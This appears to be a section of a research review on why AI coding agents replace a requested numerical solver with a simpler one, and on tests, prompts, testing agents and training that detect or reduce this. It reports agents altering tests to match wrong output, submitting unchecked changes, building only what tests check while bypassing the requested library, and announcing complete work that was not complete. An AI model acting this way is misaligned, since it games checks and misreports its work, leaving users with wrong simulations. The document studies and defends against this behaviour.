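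A test can identify the delivered scheme without relying on another model's reading of the code. If the prompt requires a separate function that advances the solution by one step for any given equation, the test can use it to take one large step on the cooling cup problem. With y = 1 and h = 3, explicit Euler returns −2, RK4 returns 1.375, implicit Euler returns 0.25 and the trapezoidal rule returns −0.2, so the test can tell the four methods apart. For programs that call a library, the test can record which solver the library ran.

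Such a test would miss a program that contains a correct implicit solver but uses a different one in its main loop, so the researchers would also have to check which solver the simulation calls. They would then have to check whether the assistant's final message disclosed any change.

The number of runs matters as much as the design. If a model delivered the requested method in all of 30 runs, its true substitution rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. With 300 runs and no substitutions, the upper limit would be about 1 percent. Distinguishing a rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent would take more than 400 runs for each model or prompt. This is feasible for short programs, since *PDEAgent-Bench* collected 11,744 first attempts from eight systems for an estimated $505 in model fees. Long projects, where a user is least likely to notice that the solver has changed, would cost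 far more per run to study.

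## Why assistants fall back on simple solvers, and what reduces it

A model may substitute a simple solver because it misjudges the problem, finds the requested method too hard to write, drops the method while repairing errors, or builds only what the tests check. Several of these likely causes could act in the same project. An experiment that counts substitutions could also help to explain them, because each cause should produce a different result when the researchers change the prompt, the tools or the tests.

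### The model misjudges the problem

If an assistant mistakes a stiff problem for an easy one, explicit Euler looks good enough. The assistant uses Euler in place of the requested scheme only if it also puts its own judgement above the user's instruction.

*SciML Agents* tested models' judgement with equations that look stiff but aren't. An equation in this style is y′ = −(1 + 5000(sin(t + π/2) − cos t))y. The 5000 looks like a sign of rapid decay, but sin(t + π/2) equals cos t, so the equation reduces to y′ = −y, the cooling cup equation. The models had to give their reasons and then answer "explicit solver" or "implicit solver". The table shows how often GPT-4.1 answered correctly.

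| Disguise | Basic prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric identities | 21.7% | 100% |
| Inverse functions, such as arcsin(sin t) | 76.4% | 100% |
| Algebraic expansions | 92.6% | 100% |

The guided prompt told the model to simplify the coefficients before deciding and gave it rough thresholds for stiffness, so the scores can't show which of the two helped. Some models didn't need this guidance. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every answer right with the basic prompt when its reasoning mode was on.

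The right answer was always the explicit solver, so every mistake was an unnecessary choice of an implicit one. These results go against the simple explanation that models underestimate stiffness. A model that always answered "explicit solver" would have scored 100 percent, so the guided scores don't show that GPT-4.1 can recognise a stiff problem. The test also required only a label, and a model that gives the right label may still write code that doesn't match it.

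A larger set of problems in the same paper does ask for code. GPT-4.1 wrote the 1,000 problems and their solutions, and the researchers dropped every problem whose solution differed from the exact formula by more than 1 percent. GPT-4.1 was told to make half the problems stiff and to choose problems on which an unsuitable method would fail. But the filter ran only the suggested method, so it didn't confirm that others would fail. A tested model succeeded if its program came within 1 percent of the exact solution. An adaptive explicit solver can do that on many stiff problems by taking short steps, so a high score is weak evidence that a model chooses methods well. The set also excludes problems without an exact formula, such as the Van der Pol oscillator.

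The main objection to this explanation is that a user who asks for BDF has already judged which solver the problem needs. Misjudgement more easily explains why an assistant picks a poor solver when the choice is left to it than why it replaces the one requested. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a sentence to half of the requests, such as "the fastest decay rate is 3000 and the run lasts 3000 time units". If misjudgement causes substitutions, they should be rarer in the requests with the added sentence.

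### The requested method is hard to write

A hand-written BDF solver has many more parts than an explicit Euler loop. An assistant that can't get them all to work may instead deliver a method it can finish, as Qiu and colleagues' agents often did when they replaced DMRG with exact diagonalisation.

In *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, Chen and Yin (2026) measured how well current models write stiff solvers using only Python and NumPy. The test problems came from systems biology, where networks of reactions are often stiff. Each model received code for the equations and had to write the integrator. A run passed if it finished within a computing budget and its largest error stayed below 10⁻⁴, relative to the larger of the reference value and 1.

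The researchers then tried to improve each solver in stages. An agent ran the solver on training problems and used diagnostic tests from published papers to find why it was slow or inaccurate. The agent then searched the papers for a method that addressed the cause and wrote it up as working code with instructions. A fresh agent with the same model received the old solver, the code and the instructions, and wrote a new solver. The table gives the results on problems the agents had not seen.

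| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate with the packet | Median error before | Median error with the packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% | 90.6% | 0.0000094 | 0.00000039 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.0% | 100% | 0.00000044 | 0.00000005 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 98.3% | 99.2% | 0.000000013 | 0.000000006 |

GPT-5.5's first solver failed on three problems in ten, so writing a robust stiff solver from scratch is still hard for some models. But the other two models passed at least 94 percent without help, so they are less likely to abandon an implicit method because they can't write one. GPT-5.5 can also write the main parts of an implicit solver, since its first program for a separate task on electricity grids used Newton's method with an exact Jacobian.

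The task required a working integrator, not a particular method, so the pass rates don't measure substitution. An adaptive explicit solver could pass if it stayed within the budget. The packet also supplied a diagnosis and working code, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models couldn't understand the problem or couldn't write the solution.

The difficulty of implementing a scheme can't explain much of the substitution when a library already provides that scheme. In SciPy, choosing the implicit BDF method over the explicit RK45 only means writing method='BDF' instead of method='RK45'. Researchers could test this explanation directly by sending the same request twice, once with SciPy allowed and once with only NumPy. If difficulty is the main cause, substitutions should almost disappear when SciPy is allowed. The explanation would still matter for code that can't use such a library,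 such as an old Fortran model or a GPU program.

### Revision rewards code that runs

Many agents write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Suppose the user asked for implicit Euler and the first version stops with a "singular matrix" error. The agent can correct the Jacobian, which may take several attempts, or replace the implicit step with explicit Euler. Either change removes the error. If the loop ends as soon as the program runs, the agent is more likely to settle on the replacement, because a shorter program has fewer places to fail. Checking for invalid numbers doesn't prevent this, since the agent can shorten the time step until explicit Euler's values are finite.

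An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. In each round, the agent tries to fix the Newton solver with probability 0.8 and switches to explicit Euler with probability 0.2. A fix works 30 percent of the time and a switch works 90 percent of the time. The probability that a round ends the loop is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 with an implicit program and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with an explicit one. Explicit Euler therefore makes up 0.18/0.42, or 43 percent, of the finished programs, although the agent switches to it in only one round out of five.

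This explanation is an inference from how the loop works, not a measured effect. Li and colleagues' debugging loop doubled the share of PDE programs that ran, but that figure doesn't show whether repairs changed the scheme. The closest evidence concerns accuracy, and it shows that asking a model to revise its solver doesn't guarantee a better one. Chen and Yin asked each of their three models to improve its own solver on three sets of problems, without giving it a diagnosis or a packet. The error fell in four of the nine cases and rose in five. Over five rounds on one set of electricity-grid problems, GPT-5.5's error rose and then settled above its starting value, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed. The original errors on the grid problems were only about 10⁻⁹, so some of these increases would not matter in practice.

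Agents also sometimes get rid of a failed test result without fixing its cause. In 30 of the 249 failed runs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program. In one of them, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In another 15 runs, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it.

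However, the same feedback can help an agent complete a difficult method. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could run and revise its code, its success rate on the finite-element tasks rose from 32.9 to 65.9 percent. On one task, which prescribed a time-stepping method for a vibrating bar, the model went from failing all five attempts to succeeding in all five. Revision may therefore reduce substitutions in some projects and increase them in others.

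Researchers could test whether repair favours simpler schemes by saving the program after every round and recording its scheme. Half of the agents would receive only error messages, and the other half would also learn whether the program still used the requested method. If repair does favour simpler schemes, the share of explicit programs should grow from round to round in the first group and stay low in the second.

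### The agent builds what is checked

An agent that can see the tests may treat passing them as the whole task. If the tests check only the answer, it can pass them without using the requested solver.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed this behaviour at Microsoft in a project unrelated to simulation. They asked agents to rebuild an interactive web table as a reusable library in a different programming framework. A set of 222 tests checked features such as sorting rows and resizing columns. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. The agents could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

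The researchers ran two models three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. The agents either had no access to the tests, could run them and read a warning that described them as "a development aid, not as the goal", or could run them without that warning. The table shows how many tests passed and in how many runs the demonstration page bypassed at least part of the library.

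| Model | No tests | Tests with the warning | Tests without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 passed; 0 of 3 runs bypassed the library | 222 passed; 0 of 3 | 222 passed; 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 passed; 0 of 3 | 161 to 222 passed; 2 of 3 | 221 or 222 passed; 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with many missing behaviours. With the tests, most scores were perfect or nearly so, but in seven of 12 runs the demonstration page contained its own version of a function that belonged in the library, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and produced no library. In another run, the agent announced a complete library although three of the four main functions existed only in the demonstration page. That message would have misled a user in the same way as a solver called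 implicit_step that contains explicit Euler.

To confirm which code was running, Ma and colleagues emptied functions in the library and repeated the tests. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they emptied the library's resizing function, so the page did not depend on it. In a run that did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A user can check a solver the same way by making the implicit step function return its input unchanged and rerunning the simulation. If the output stays the same, the main loop never used that function.

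Accuracy tests leave the same gap as the web tests, because they check a program's result but not which part of the program produced it. In Linghu and Wang's experiment, for example, 125 programs passed by returning an exact solution. *FOMTools* (Ranjan, Deza and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar gap in AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs. AlgoTune's tests validate only the final outputs, so an agent can change the algorithm.

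Moving a sorting function to the wrong file did not affect the web tests, but replacing a solver can make a numerical test harder to pass. On a very stiff problem, for example, a limit on the number of slope evaluations would rule out explicit Euler, so an agent that builds only what the tests check would have a reason to write the implicit solver. Depending on the test, the same tendency could cause a substitution or prevent one.

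The Microsoft experiment is also small, with two models, one task and three runs per condition. In one run with tests available, GPT-5.5 never ran them and built a proper library that passed 161 of them. This suggests that working with the tests, not just having them, changed what the agents built, but it is a single run.

A version of the experiment for solvers would ask agents for implicit Euler on a mildly stiff problem under three conditions: no tests, accuracy tests, and accuracy tests plus a test that takes one large step on the cooling cup. If agents build what the tests check, substitutions should be most common with accuracy tests alone.

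### A request that includes its own test

A user can't control how a model was trained but can make the request harder to misread and easier to check. The request should name the method, its order, the tolerance and a refinement test, and say what to do if the method fails. For a hand-written second-order BDF solver, it could read:

> Write a NumPy program that solves y′ = f(t, y) with the second-order BDF method and a fixed step h. Take the first step with implicit Euler. Solve each implicit equation by Newton's method, using the exact Jacobian, until the correction is below 10⁻¹⁰. Run it on y′ = −y to t = 1 with h = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 and report the observed order, which should be close to 2. Then run y′ = −1000(y − cos t) − sin t from y(0) = 1.5 to t = 1 with h = 0.1. Report the error at the end, which should be below 0.001, and the number of calls to f. Use the same step function for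 the tests and the simulation. If you can't get this method to work, stop and tell me instead of using another one.

Each of the usual replacements fails at least one of these tests. Both Euler methods and RK4 fail the order test. The trapezoidal rule has order 2 and remains stable, but about two thirds of the initial gap of 0.5 is left after ten steps. Counting calls to f detects programs that take shorter steps without reporting it. BDF with Newton's method needs about 20 calls for the stiff run, while explicit Euler needs at least 500.

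Other second-order implicit methods that strongly damp stiff errors would still pass, but a user who needs BDF itself can check the values computed after two or three steps against the BDF formula. With SciPy, the request can be much shorter. The user only has to specify BDF and the tolerances and ask for the number of matrix factorisations, which SciPy's solver reports and which is zero for an explicit method.

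Clear instructions don't guarantee compliance. In the Microsoft experiment, every agent was told to build reusable parts rather than a single demonstration program, yet seven of the twelve runs bypassed the library. The warning about the tests may have helped, since two of six runs bypassed the library with it and five of six did without it. But the version without the warning also left out other guidance, and six runs per version are too few to measure the warning's effect.

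Experienced developers often give an agent much more than the name of a method. In February, Rackauckas (2026) published two of his own prompts in *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*. One concerns two BDF-type solvers in a Julia library. These solvers used a general-purpose formula to calculate values between steps, although a better one for these methods already existed elsewhere in the code.

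His prompt pointed to the lines containing the better formula and to another family of stiff solvers that already handled interpolation correctly. It also named the relevant tests and explained which stored values the formula needed. An agent with these instructions can adapt existing code, so it has little reason to invent a simpler formula. The other prompt explained why an awkward piece of code was written the way it was before asking the agent to restructure it, and required all the related tests to pass.

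Rackauckas compares this to working with a graduate student, who needs enough information to do the job. He reports that many of the changes his agents propose succeed, but he doesn't compare detailed prompts with short ones. His prompts also depend on knowing the answer in advance. A scientist who asks for a BDF solver because they can't write one would struggle to supply the same detail, though they could still ask the agent to follow a trusted implementation.

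### A separate testing agent

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* tried dividing the work between two agents to keep an agent's misunderstandings out of its tests. The coder writes the function and can run it at most three times before handing over a version. The tester receives the task description and a compiled copy that it can run without seeing the source code. It writes its own tests, keeps them for later versions and sends the coder comments with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can approve the final program.

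The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8 percent with GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, and 84.7 percent with the roles reversed. When each model wrote the program alone in a single response, the chance was 68.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The first pairing had an estimated 97.6 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts.

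In one task, on a stretchy material, the tester found errors that a comparison with a known solution had missed. Claude Fable 5.1, the coder, wrote a program that matched the known solution, for uniform stretching, to about 10⁻¹¹. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, then tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. The coder corrected one part of the calculation, but four tests still failed. Next, the tester moved the whole boundary by the same distance, which should move every interior point equally, but one point moved by the wrong amount. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative in the finite-element functions. The third version passed all 27 tests the tester had collected by then, as well as the independent evaluation.

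The comparison overstates the second agent's contribution because the models working alone could not run their code. Letting Claude Opus 5 run and revise its code, without a separate tester, raised its chance of three successes from 65.9 to 77.1 percent. The paper calls its two-agent experiment exploratory and recommends comparing one agent with two on the same computing budget.

A tester that can't read the source has to identify the scheme from its behaviour. One large step on the cooling cup would distinguish explicit from implicit Euler, but only if the tester runs that test. Tests that focus on accuracy could approve an accurate program with the wrong solver. Approved programs weren't always accurate either. Six of the 85 approved in the better pairing failed the independent evaluation, as did ten in the other pairing. A user who sets up a testing agent should therefore tell it which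 property to check, such as stability at ten times the explicit limit, and let it or a third agent read the source as well.

### Training on numerical accuracy

Cai and colleagues first trained small models on examples from 71 standard solvers for eight kinds of PDE. The models then wrote new programs, which the researchers scored for accuracy as well as valid output. Further training made the models more likely to write programs like those with the highest scores.

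Invalid programs scored zero. For valid programs, the score included the factor e^(−E/0.05), where E is the relative error. This factor is 0.37 for an error of 5 percent, 0.82 for 1 percent and 0.98 for 0.1 percent. Another factor compared how closely the computed and reference solutions satisfied the equation. If the score checked only that the code runs, programs at all three error levels would score 1.

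To isolate the effect of scoring accuracy, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with only the validity check and once with the accuracy factor as well. A program succeeded if its error was at most 1 percent. Adding the accuracy factor raised the chance that a single attempt succeeded from 58 to 71 percent. On ten kinds of PDE that were not in the training set, the chance rose from 3 percent to only 10 percent.

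The prompts left the method open, and an accurate explicit program received the same reward as an equally accurate implicit one, so this training doesn't teach a model to deliver the method a user names. After training, the models more often combined finite differences with Runge–Kutta steps and a limit on the step size, which is a sensible default for many of the training problems. But a model that has learned to rely on this combination may also use it when a user asks for a spectral or an implicit method, so training on accuracy could make some substitutions more likely.

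Developers could discourage this substitution by naming a method in the training prompts and giving zero to programs that use another one without disclosing it. They would need an automatic check of the scheme, such as the one-step test, and would have to vary it, or the model might learn to pass that test and use a different solver elsewhere. They should also give some credit to programs labeled as using another method. Otherwise, a model that can't write the requested solver would get the same score whether or not it disclosed the substitution.

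### Comparing every step with a reference

A more direct check compares the intermediate values. Ranjan and colleagues use it for optimisation, where an algorithm improves a guess over many rounds. The user writes the rule for one round in Python, and the software records it. A coding agent later translates the rule into C or graphics-processor code and makes that code faster.

Before the agent starts, the software runs its extracted rule and the user's original on the same sample problems and compares their values after every round. After the agent translates the code, and again after it optimises it, the software compares the new program's output with a reference run. If a comparison fails, the developers can tell whether the error arose in recording the method or in the agent's work. Every program in the experiments passed, including the fastest C versions, which ran 162 times as fast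 as the Python ones.

The same approach suits a time-stepping method, because two integrators can reach similar final values through very different steps. On the cooling cup with h = 0.2, explicit Euler gives 0.004 at t = 5 and implicit Euler gives 0.010. A test with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept either in place of the other. After one step, the values are 0.800 and 0.833, so the same test would reject the substitution.

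The user needs a reference program that uses the requested scheme. It can be slow and handle only a small problem, so implicit Euler with Newton's method fits in about 20 lines, short enough to read in full. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that matching values on a few samples don't prove that two programs always agree. The samples should include the stiffest case the user expects, because a program that switches solvers only in difficult cases would match the reference on easy ones.
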